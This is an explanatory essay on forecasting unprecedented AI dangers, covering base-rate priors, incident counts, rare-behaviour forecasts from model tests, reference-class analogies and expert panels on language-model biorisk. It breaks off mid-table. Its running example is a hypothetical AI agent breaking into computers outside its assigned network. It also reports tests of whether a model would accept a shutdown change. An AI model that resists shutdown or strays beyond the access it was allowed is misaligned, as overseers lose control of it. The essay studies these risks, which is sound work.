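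Davidson rejects this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of being developed in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly ones. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so a prior that makes early success likely will still be too optimistic decades later.

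His version has four inputs, which are the date when counting starts, the definition of a trial, the chance of success in the first trial, and the number of "virtual successes". The last of these sets how fast repeated failure lowers the estimate. If the chance in the first trial is 1/*N* and there are *v* virtual successes, then after *n* failures the chance in the next trial is

1 / (*N* + *n*/*v*)

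Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior both use *N* = 2, with *v* = 1 and *v* = ½ respectively. Davidson mostly uses one virtual success and puts the first-year chance of AGI between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

He takes that range from four reference classes. One contains ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He lists 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He uses made-up figures to show how a reference class becomes an input. If researchers solved a quarter of hard computer science problems within 20 years, the first-year chance would be 1/61. Setting the input from a fixed period also solves the problem of units, because shorter trials each get a lower chance.

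With the central value, 64 failures lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4%. That chance is 8% if a trial is instead a fixed percentage increase in the total work done by researchers, and 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in the computing power used for the largest systems. Both were growing fast, so Davidson expected many such trials before 2036. His overall estimate was 8%, and plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%. He set the weights on the different versions by intuition and calls his arguments for the first-trial chance fairly weak.

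The same method applies to the break-in question. The next table uses one virtual success and the same three-year record with no cases. In the last column, each unit of agent use is a trial, and use doubles at the invented rate given above.

| Assumed chance in the first trial | Next year, if each year is one trial | Next year, if use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace's rule) | 20% | 50% |
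| 1 in 10 | 7.7% | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0% | 7.0% |

If each year is one trial, three years without an event lower an initial estimate of 10% to 7.7% but barely change one of 1%. Someone who starts at 1% is therefore relying almost entirely on that initial estimate. The method at least makes this reliance explicit, so two people who disagree can see whether they differ about the initial estimate or about the growth in use.

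One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, Epoch AI's 2022 visual guide, objected in a comment that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" in AGI research, let alone to give it a probability that affects all later trials. Davidson argues in his report that the trials need not be real, because the inputs amount to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will take. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but whoever chooses the inputs still has to judge how hard the task looked at the start.

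The method also leaves out evidence about how close the event is. Davidson says this makes his near-term figures for AGI too high, since the systems of the time fell far short of it. On the break-in question, the omission could make the figures too low. A forecaster who has seen agents break into practice networks has a reason to go above any figure in the table, because neither the clean record nor the reference classes reflect that evidence.

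### Forecasts from incident counts

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported incidents. It covers many kinds of harm, including discrimination, misinformation, fraud and system failures, and groups multiple reports of the same event into one incident. In total, it contains enough incidents for an ordinary statistical model.

A common choice is Poisson regression, which models the number of events in a period. In its simplest form, the expected number μ in year *t* follows

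log μ = α + β*t*

so the expected count grows by the same percentage every year. Modellers often let the growth rate change at a certain date or give recent years more weight. The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, which makes the variance of the count equal to its mean. Incident counts usually vary more than that, because one popular product or a wave of press attention can produce many reports at once. A negative binomial model allows for the extra variation and gives wider ranges.

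A 2025 copy of the database lists 98 incidents for 2022, 149 for 2023 and 215 for 2024. Extending the 2022–2023 growth rate to 2024 gives about 227 incidents, 5% more than the number recorded. One successful projection proves little, but it shows why totals are easier to forecast than first cases. Such a forecast could help a regulator decide how many investigators to hire.

The incident count for the latest year is always too low at first, because some incidents enter the database months after they happen. A simple correction scales up the partial count. If the database usually has 40% of a year's incidents by the end of June, 80 incidents by that date suggest a total of 200. A better correction uses dated copies of the database to measure how long incidents take to appear. Both assume that future delays will resemble past ones, but a company investigating its own AI agent may take much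 longer to disclose a case than a newspaper takes to report a chatbot's mistake. Neither correction helps with a category that has no recorded incidents, because there is no count to scale up.

Forecasts of the total number of incidents also help little in estimating the chance of a new kind. Suppose that none of the 462 incidents from 2022 to 2024 was a break-in by an AI agent, and that a model predicts 300 incidents of all kinds for the next year. If each incident counts as a trial, Laplace's rule gives a 39% chance that at least one of the 300 will be such a break-in. If the model instead predicts 600 because fake videos are spreading, the chance rises to 56%, although nothing about break-ins has changed.

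Dividing the total number of incidents into categories doesn't solve the problem of forecasting a category with no recorded cases. A model that learns each category's share from past data gives an empty category a share of zero, unless the modeller sets a minimum, in which case the forecast for that category comes from the minimum. The database also contains only publicly reported incidents, so a rising count can mean more harm, more reporting, or both.

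### Forecasts from tests

Developers can run tests before anything has gone wrong outside the laboratory. But a test with no failures, like a record with no incidents, doesn't show that the rate is zero. If 1,000 test queries produce no harmful answers, then by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the next 1,000 queries would have a 95% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

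*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures each query's risk, which is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to it. A model's answers vary, so the same query might produce one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, a risk of 0.01%. A test that records only one answer per query usually cannot distinguish that risk from zero. Measuring the risk itself lets the researchers use queries that rarely produce harmful answers to estimate the highest risk in a much larger set of queries.

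They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample. For each query with risk *p*, they calculate a score ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises with the risk. They then assume that among the riskiest queries

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

They fit the line to the ten riskiest test queries and extend it to rarer ones. In practice, this means that whenever the number of queries grows tenfold, the exponent of the highest risk shrinks by a constant factor. Suppose the highest risk is about 10⁻⁴ in 100 queries and 10⁻³ in 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75, and the forecast applies that factor again at each step. The figures here are invented:

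| Number of queries | Highest risk as a power of ten | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁴ | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻³ | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·²⁵ | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁶⁹ | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·²⁷ | 5.4% |

The forecast's two main assumptions are that real queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the pattern of the far rarer ones. Because the line is fitted to only ten points, another random set of test queries can produce a noticeably different line.

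Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024. Some tests measured the risk that a model would reveal dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets, of up to 90,000 queries for the highest risk. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed answer or keyword instead of every possible harmful answer. The next table gives the average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries.

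| Quantity forecast | Extreme value method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk of any query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, with one answer per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest risk were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been much further off. With 900 test queries and 90,000 later ones, 86% were within a factor of ten. The extreme value method underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

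The researchers also gave a model multiple-choice questions, such as whether to accept a change that would temporarily shut it down. They varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant for different jobs, and forecast the highest probability that it would choose the harmful option. The average error was 5 percentage points. When no test instructions had made the harmful option more likely than not, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Developers would most need a forecast in these cases, but the improvement over the simpler method was small. Answers to invented multiple-choice questions may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

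### Cheaper measurements and new queries

If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times, a tester would need to collect 10,000 answers, on average, to see one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce the number needed. The researchers sample answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful ones more often, then correct for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times more likely from the altered version than from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a case. The estimates matched those from direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a risk of around 1 in 10,000.

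This makes it practical to measure actual harmful answers, whereas Jones and colleagues mostly used a fixed answer as a stand-in. But the method requires access to the model's internal parameters, so an outside tester usually cannot use it without the developer's help. A second language model decides which answers are harmful, and its mistakes carry over into the estimate.

Angell and colleagues then forecast what would happen on new queries. Let *Q* be the risk of a randomly chosen query and τ a threshold above which the risk is unacceptable. The chance that at least one of *n* independent queries exceeds the threshold is

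1 − P(*Q* ≤ τ)ⁿ

If one query in 100,000 exceeds the threshold τ, P(*Q* ≤ τ) is 0.99999. The chance that at least one query exceeds τ is then about 1% for a thousand queries, 63% for 100,000, and above 99.99% for a million. A small trial with selected users could easily miss a problem that is almost certain to appear after release.

The formula needs an accurate estimate of that share. In Jones and colleagues' tests, forecasts of the share above a threshold were wrong by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. If the forecast share is one in 100,000, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of 100,000 queries exceeds the threshold. If the true share is six times lower or higher, the chance is 15% or 99.8%. If no test query exceeds the threshold and the tester uses the observed share, the formula gives zero for any number of queries. The tester then has to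 extrapolate from the observed data, as Jones and colleagues do.

Angell and colleagues tested the formula on 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each. They measured the risk of a random 30% of the queries and used the results to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were close, but the test was fairly easy because a random split would have put differently worded versions of nearly every request in both groups. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the formula would work on kinds of requests that no tester had included.

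Jones and colleagues also found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to get around the model's safeguards, could change a request's risk by several powers of ten. A test set with the right topics but unrealistic wording could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the risk in real use. They did not study differences between test queries and real ones, and they acknowledge that people trying to misuse a model may change their queries in response to how it behaves. Their largest forecasts covered three powers of ten. They argue that the line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

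Applying these methods to break-ins would require a different kind of test, because both groups measured single answers, while an agent takes many steps and reacts to what it finds. Angell and colleagues propose extending their method to longer exchanges by simulating the user, but they have not tried it. A tester would also need realistic tasks and a measure of near misses, such as the probability that an agent tries to reach a computer outside its assigned network. If customers then gave the agent tools or system access that the tests had not included, the measured probabilities might no longer apply.

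## Forecasting by analogy

An event that has never happened may still resemble past events. Forecasting by analogy means taking a reference class from those related cases. For example, on 1 January 2026, a forecaster with no recorded break-ins by AI agents to study could look at the history of computer worms, security testing or early aircraft.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a small team on a new decision-making course for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the Ministry of Education, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked a member with long experience of such work to think of similar projects. The man said that about 40% of those teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Kahneman's project took eight years. Green and Armstrong (2004)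 retell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to show how asking for comparable cases can change a forecast.

Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argue in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call this the inside view, which starts from the plan and imagined scenarios. The outside view ignores most details of the case and starts from what happened in a class of similar cases. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the close match between the outside-view forecast and the outcome in his own story a fluke. He claims only that the outside view gives a rough idea of the right range, and only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly.

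Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, developed this idea into a method called reference class forecasting. The planner selects comparable finished projects, records how their results differed from the plans, and estimates where the new project will fall within that range. In the simplest version, described in Collins's *The outside view*, the average of the class becomes the forecast. In a hypothetical case where comparable railways had cost an average of 40% more than planned, a line estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £140 million. Collins reports that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, and that officials used Flyvbjerg's database in decisions on Edinburgh's tram and London's Crossrail.

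The American Planning Association recommended reference class forecasting for non-routine projects in 2005, as Flyvbjerg notes in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. But even a non-routine railway can be compared with other railways. In the McKinsey interview *How to take the 'outside view'*, Lovallo describes a case where the comparisons were less obvious. During the Iraq War, Colonel Kalev Sepp put together 53 cases in 72 hours to help redirect the American effort, with what Lovallo calls temporary success. A forecaster facing a new kind of AI danger is closer to Sepp's position than to a railway planner's, because the forecaster has to decide which cases belong in the reference class.

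### Structured analogies

People who compare cases informally often stop at the first one that suits them. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, after comparing it with the port of Milford Haven in Wales. Critics pointed out that Milford Haven had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996, a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

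Green and Armstrong's remedy, structured analogies, separates recalling cases from making the forecast. An administrator describes the situation and recruits experts, ideally at least five. Each expert lists as many analogies as possible. For each analogy, the expert notes similarities and differences, rates its similarity to the new situation from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one of the new situation's possible outcomes. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome of the analogy that the expert had rated most similar.

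They tested the procedure on eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover, a nurses' pay dispute and a threat to bomb a neighbouring country's dam. Experts received descriptions of up to two pages, disguised where necessary, and chose from three to six possible outcomes. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who recognised the conflict. The percentages below are averages across the eight conflicts.

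| Forecasts | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random | – | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 106 | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 97 | 46% |
| Experts with one analogy | 53 | 38% |
| Experts with two or more analogies | 44 | 56% |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 23 | 60% |

Structured analogies did better than unaided judgment on seven conflicts and worse on the nurses' dispute, and two conflicts account for about three-quarters of the net improvement. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. Of the 106 unaided forecasts, 44 came from people who had received the structured questionnaire but could think of no analogies. Those who recalled several may have understood the conflict better to begin with, so the number of analogies may partly reflect forecasting ability. Long experience does not explain the difference,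 since experts with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than the others.

The fixed rule seems to have helped. Experts who listed analogies and then made their own forecasts were right 42% of the time. In 22 cases, their forecasts contradicted their analogies, and only 25% of those forecasts were right. Applying the rule to the same analogies gave the right outcome 45% of the time. Using all the analogies instead of the most similar one lowered accuracy to 39% or 40%, whether or not the researchers weighted them by similarity. With only eight conflicts, this is weak evidence against weighting, but it does not suggest that weighting improves forecasts.

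None of these experiments tested probabilities for rare events. The procedure selected one outcome from a short list in which every outcome had a reasonable chance. Asking people to recall cases is also riskier when the event is rare, because they remember disasters better than uneventful cases in the same class. Estimating an accident rate from ten famous accidents requires also counting the occasions when no accident happened.

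### Later tests

In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (2014), Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes in an EU country, one subsidising students' laptops and the other teaching parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement, and twenty used a simpler version of structured analogies in which they made the final forecast themselves. The average percentage error was 95% with unaided judgement and 87% with analogies.

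That improvement came entirely from one of the five questions, which asked how many weeks half the eligible students would take to join the laptop scheme. Without that question, the average error was 65% for unaided judgement and 72% for analogies. But the experts recalled an average of only about 0.8 analogies per scheme, so many were hardly using the method. A Delphi group of ten reduced the error by 27%. A group of five who shared their analogies over dinner reduced it by 54%, but this was a single group, and all five members had high expertise.

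Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami, in *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, gave business students a disguised description of a space mission and asked what share of its objectives it would achieve. With five answer options, guessing would be right 20% of the time. Students were right 22.6% of the time unaided and 27.3% of the time with analogies, but fewer students took part in the analogy round, so both percentages correspond to about twelve correct answers. Groups that discussed their analogies were right 57% of the time, but there were at most eight groups, and their members had already considered the question twice.

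These tests suggest that analogies help most when people have several good ones and work with other people to compare them. However, Green and Armstrong found no benefit from collaboration. Experts who collaborated got 42% of their forecasts right, and those who worked alone got 44%.

### Three classes for a break-in

Three classes seem reasonable for the break-in question. The counts for the first two are invented to show the arithmetic.

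Computer worms are programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without further human action. Suppose at least one worm entered systems without permission in 18 of the past 20 years. The base rate is then 90% a year.

Security testers attack a client's systems under contract and occasionally reach a machine outside the agreed targets. If this happens in one test in 2,000, and AI agents make the error at the same rate in 200 comparable tests this year, the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)²⁰⁰, or 9.5%. With 2,000 tests it would be 63%, so the forecaster needs to know the number of tests as well as the error rate.

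Real dates are available for early accidents with some other technologies. On the day the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in 1830, a locomotive fatally injured the politician William Huskisson. Powered flight began in December 1903, and a passenger first died in an aeroplane crash in September 1908. The first nuclear reactor started up in 1942, and the first serious reactor accident happened ten years later at Chalk River in Canada. The earlier calculations assumed three years of agent use without a disclosed break-in, so the comparable cases are technologies that had no accident in their first three years. The railway doesn't qualify because Huskisson's accident happened on its opening day. Aircraft and reactors do, and neither had its first accident in the fourth year. With zero cases out of two, Laplace's rule gives a 25% probability of a first accident in that year.

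Two forecasters might accept all three figures but rate the classes differently if one thinks human supervision of agents matters most and the other thinks the way software spreads matters most.

| Class | Chance in the next year | Similarity rating, supervision | Similarity rating, spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer worms | 90% | 3 | 8 |
| Security tests | 9.5% | 8 | 3 |
| Early accidents | 25% | 4 | 4 |

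A similarity-weighted average multiplies each analogy's probability by its similarity rating, adds the results and divides by the sum of the ratings. For the forecaster who stresses supervision, this gives (3 × 90% + 8 × 9.5% + 4 × 25%) / 15, or about 30%. For the other forecaster, it gives 57%. Under Green and Armstrong's rule of using only the most similar analogy, the forecasts would be 9.5% and 90%. Averaging narrows the disagreement from about 80 percentage points to 27. The remaining gap comes entirely from the ratings, and there are no past outcomes to show whose ratings are better.

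Averaging is also appropriate only if the classes are competing descriptions of the same event. If an agent could cause a break-in in two separate ways, by spreading like a worm or by straying during a test, the chance that at least one happens is at least as high as the chance of the likelier one.

### Disputed base rates in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including 14 in biological risk, from June to October 2022. Participants wrote down their reasons, argued in teams and revised their forecasts. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams describes how they disagreed over base rates even when they had centuries of history to draw on.

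One question was about a natural pathogen killing more than 1% of the world's population within a five-year period. Teams mostly gave base rates between 0.1% and 0.5% a year, depending on the period they chose, which epidemics they included and how far they trusted old records. Over the 78 years to 2100, a rate of 0.1% implies a 7.5% chance of at least one such epidemic, and 0.5% implies 32%. The most common rates, 0.3% to 0.35%, imply about 21% to 24%.

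The final median forecasts were much lower, at 3.63% for superforecasters and 8.14% for biological-risk experts. Most participants had adjusted the historical rate downwards, often because of vaccines, antibiotics and disease surveillance. These adjustments lowered the commonly cited rate by a factor of roughly three to six, so they affected the forecasts about as much as the choice of base rate did.

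For bioweapons and laboratory leaks, participants also disagreed about what counted as a case. Some wanted to count only confirmed use of a bioweapon, while others would include suspected use, failed attempts, or groups that would have used one if they could have obtained it. For leaks, they argued over whether to count suspected cases and near misses. Most counted only events that would have resolved the question as "yes", so the base rate for most bioweapons questions was zero. Forecasters face the same choice with AI agents, where they could count only confirmed break-ins or also attempts that a firewall stopped.

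Williams reports no suspected case of a non-state group killing 1,000 people with a bioweapon, which gives a base rate of zero. Yet the median superforecaster expected one such event by 2050, and the median biological-risk expert expected two. They must have relied on considerations other than the base rate, such as cheaper technology and the motives of possible attackers. For attacks killing more than 100,000 people, the experts' median forecast was zero and the superforecasters' was slightly higher.

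Superforecasters and biological-risk experts agreed most closely where history was most informative. Their median probabilities that a natural pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity were 1% and 0.85%, respectively. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen, which has no precedent, the superforecasters' median was 0.01% and the experts' was 1%. Only seven biological-risk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had recruited some experts through groups concerned with existential risk, so the experts' median may not represent the field.

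### Language models and the choice of class

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026) instructs a language model to start its forecast from a base rate, as do the instructions described earlier. The model must also label each piece of evidence as an established fact, a plausible inference or a guess. It would be useful to label each analogy the same way.

Instructing language models to use base rates or analogies has had little measurable effect on their forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a basic prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions about subjects such as conflict, economics and weather. The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, were between 0.208 and 0.227. Asking for a base rate first lowered the score by 0.011, asking for several reference classes by 0.004, and asking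 for analogies by 0.002, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning, which means updating a starting probability with each piece of evidence, raised the score by 0.030, a statistically significant change.

The experiment measured the effect of giving a model an instruction but did not grade the reference classes or analogies the model chose, so it cannot show whether a model would choose sensible comparisons for an AI danger. Newer models may choose better ones, but testing this would require scoring the choice of class separately from the final forecast.

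People may benefit more from similar advice. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments in which training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. The training included advice to consider several reference classes, but it also covered overconfidence and averaging predictions, among other things, so the advice about reference classes may not account for all of the improvement.

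### Choosing an analogy to fit the conclusion

A critic could object that forecasters can choose a conclusion first and then find an analogy to support it. An alarmed forecaster could use the worm class to reach 90%, and a relaxed one could use the security-test class to reach 9.5%. This risk is greater when forecasters pick the classes after they know the outcome.

The usual reply is that forecasters who name no class are still relying on one. Someone who says 2% because a break-in "feels unlikely" is treating it like other events that feel unlikely, without saying what they are or how often they happened. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) mentions a stronger version from the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argues that every probability depends on some way of describing the event. If he is right, forecasters who refuse to choose a class have still chosen one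 without stating it.

This reply justifies stating the class, but it does not show that the class is a good one. *A Unifying Perspective* goes further and argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because forecasters can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the kind of event they are interested in. That is sensible advice for ordinary questions, but a first break-in by an AI agent has no past events of its kind on which to check calibration. Green and Armstrong's results also give little support to relying on a single analogy. Experts who had one analogy were right 38% of the time, compared with 34% for those who had looked for analogies and found none.

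Another objection is that AI differs from every older technology in its speed and in how easily it can be copied. Speed mainly affects which unit to count in. If an agent does in a day what a human tester does in a month, a yearly rate based on human testers is misleading, but a rate per test may still be useful.

Copying is harder to allow for, because copies of the same model may share the same fault. In the security-test example, 200 independent tests, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of error, gave a 9.5% chance of at least one error. If all 200 agents instead behave identically, the chance of any error is only 0.05%, but an error would involve all 200 agents going outside their targets. The expected number of errors is 0.1 in both cases. For a given error rate, copying can therefore make a first incident less likely but much larger, and a forecast based on human testers would not account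 for this.

Computer worms share AI's speed and ease of copying, but they follow fixed instructions and their authors usually intend them to spread. Each reference class matches some features of an AI agent and lacks others. When an administrator cannot find unbiased experts to help describe the situation, Green and Armstrong advise consulting people with opposing biases. The same precaution would make sense for choosing reference classes, with each side naming its comparisons before anyone calculates a probability.

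## Judgement from experts and trained forecasters

Priors and analogies both need inputs that only judgement can supply, such as the chance of success in a first trial or the similarity of two technologies. Organisers can ask a panel for those inputs or for the whole forecast. In two studies, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panels about biological danger from language models and could soon compare some of the answers with results. One panel expected models to reach a test score years later than they did, and the other expected models to give far more practical help than they did.

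### Choosing the panel

The organiser of a forecasting exercise can recruit domain experts, superforecasters or both. A virologist, for example, knows which laboratory steps tend to fail. A superforecaster may know little virology, but has practice in turning incomplete evidence into probabilities and has seen how accurate their past forecasts were.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares experts and superforecasters on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament, all of which had closed by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. The tournament's long-range questions, on which they disagreed most, are still open.

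Experts also drop out more often than superforecasters. According to Williams, half of the tournament's specialists in biological risk left before the final survey, compared with 16 of the 89 superforecasters. Those who stay may hold different views from those who leave. Experts may also have chosen their field because they already thought the danger was large, so it helps to report each group's answers separately.

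### Asking for ranges

People asked for a best guess and a range tend to give ranges that are too narrow. An organiser can try to prevent this by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values first, because people who start with a best guess often stay close to it. The organiser can also give the range an exact meaning by asking for percentiles. For *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, six experts and five superforecasters gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The true value should fall below a person's 5th percentile one time in twenty, and above their 95th equally often. An organiser can check this once the true answers to enough questions are known.

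A third approach lets people choose their own range and then state how sure they are that it contains the answer. Suppose an expert expects 20% of novices to complete a laboratory task, gives a range of 10% to 40%, and is 60% sure of that range. To compare it with other people's 90% ranges, the organiser can multiply the distance from 20% to each end by 90/60, or 1.5, which gives a range of 5% to 50%. This is a rough convention, but it keeps readers from mistaking a narrow range held with little confidence for precise knowledge.

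Ranges are harder to check on yes/no questions. A forecaster might put the chance of a break-in at 3%, with a range of 1% to 10%. The range shows how much the estimate might change with more information, but whether or not the break-in happens, the outcome can't show if the range was too narrow.

### Delphi and IDEA

Because a Delphi process is anonymous, participants can more easily disagree with a famous colleague, or change their minds between rounds without embarrassment. They may also widen their ranges after reading a good argument for a much higher or lower figure. But they may move towards the middle only because others are there, which makes the group look more certain without making it more accurate.

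The IDEA protocol is a related procedure with four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Each person first researches the question and answers alone, giving a low value, a high value and a best guess. The group then sees all the answers and discusses the differences with a facilitator, who makes sure everyone understands the question the same way and asks for evidence against the popular view. Participants then make a second estimate in private, and the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically. Participants don't have to agree on an answer, so a well-argued minority view is still reflected in the result.

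The method used to combine individual estimates matters a great deal for rare events. Suppose five people put the probability of a danger at 0.005%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%. The median is 0.3%, but the mean is 1.3% because it depends heavily on the most worried person's estimate. Using the median discards anything that person knows and the others don't, while using the mean roughly quadruples the estimate even if that person has simply misjudged a small number. An organiser who chooses the method after seeing the answers can therefore choose the conclusion.

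### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a way to weight experts who have no track record. Alongside the real questions, each expert answers test questions from the same field. The organiser knows the test answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. The test can be done in an afternoon, and the scores are used to weight each expert's answers to the real questions.

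Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every test question. These three values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Let *p* stand for these expected shares and *s* for the shares the expert actually achieved on *N* questions. The mismatch is

*I* = Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least this large by chance. For large *N*, statisticians calculate it by comparing 2*NI* with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert's weight is this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, or zero if the score is below a cut-off.

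Take two invented experts and ten test questions:

| | Answers below the 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above the 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Expert B's ranges missed the true value six times in ten. Even if B's ranges were three times as informative as Expert A's, A would get more than 100 times as much weight as B. Calibration scores vary by such large factors that narrow ranges cannot make up for overconfidence.

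The method works only if skill on the test questions carries over to the real ones. For a new kind of AI danger, suitable test questions are scarce. Unpublished results from recent model evaluations could provide test questions for forecasts about capabilities, but would work less well for forecasts about harm. A score based on ten questions also depends a lot on luck.

### The 2025 study of biological risk

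*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of how language models might change the risk of an epidemic. The institute recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% held a doctorate.

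Participants estimated the chance that human action, whether deliberate or accidental, would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated this chance again under each of 13 scenarios about what language models could do by early 2026. In one scenario, a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it.

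The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team. Some other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

A person's overall estimate must be the average of their risk estimates with and without models matching the team, weighted by the probability of each case. Someone who says 0.3% overall and 1.5% with a match can therefore give the match a probability of at most 20%. If they gave it 10%, their estimate without a match would be (0.3% − 0.1 × 1.5%) / 0.9, or about 0.17%. The two medians, 0.3% and 1.5%, need not come from the same person, but they are consistent with a panel that considered an early match unlikely.

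The rise to 1.5% does not measure the effect of troubleshooting skill alone. Anyone told that a model had matched the top team by early 2026 would also infer that AI in general was advancing quickly, and might raise their estimate for that reason.

Most experts expected the capabilities in the scenarios to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent expected a model to match the top team on the virology test after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, the nonprofit that developed the test, then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. According to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, models had probably also reached a second capability, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

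The panel was more hopeful about safeguards. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Nobody can score these forecasts yet. The same panel misjudged the date of the match by at least five years, but an error about the speed of AI does not show that they misjudged DNA screening.

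### The wet-lab trial

A model that can answer questions about experiments might still be of little use to someone who has never done one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a wet lab, where people handle real cells and chemicals. Earlier trials of practical laboratory work had been short or had at most ten participants.

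The nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and language models. The models included o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with their safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. Participants got objectives but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use. Assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

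In the three core tasks, which stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, participants had to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two tasks tested whether participants could handle tiny volumes of liquid and measure RNA.

| Task | Succeeded with internet only | Succeeded with internet and models |
|---|---|---|
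| Handling small volumes | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
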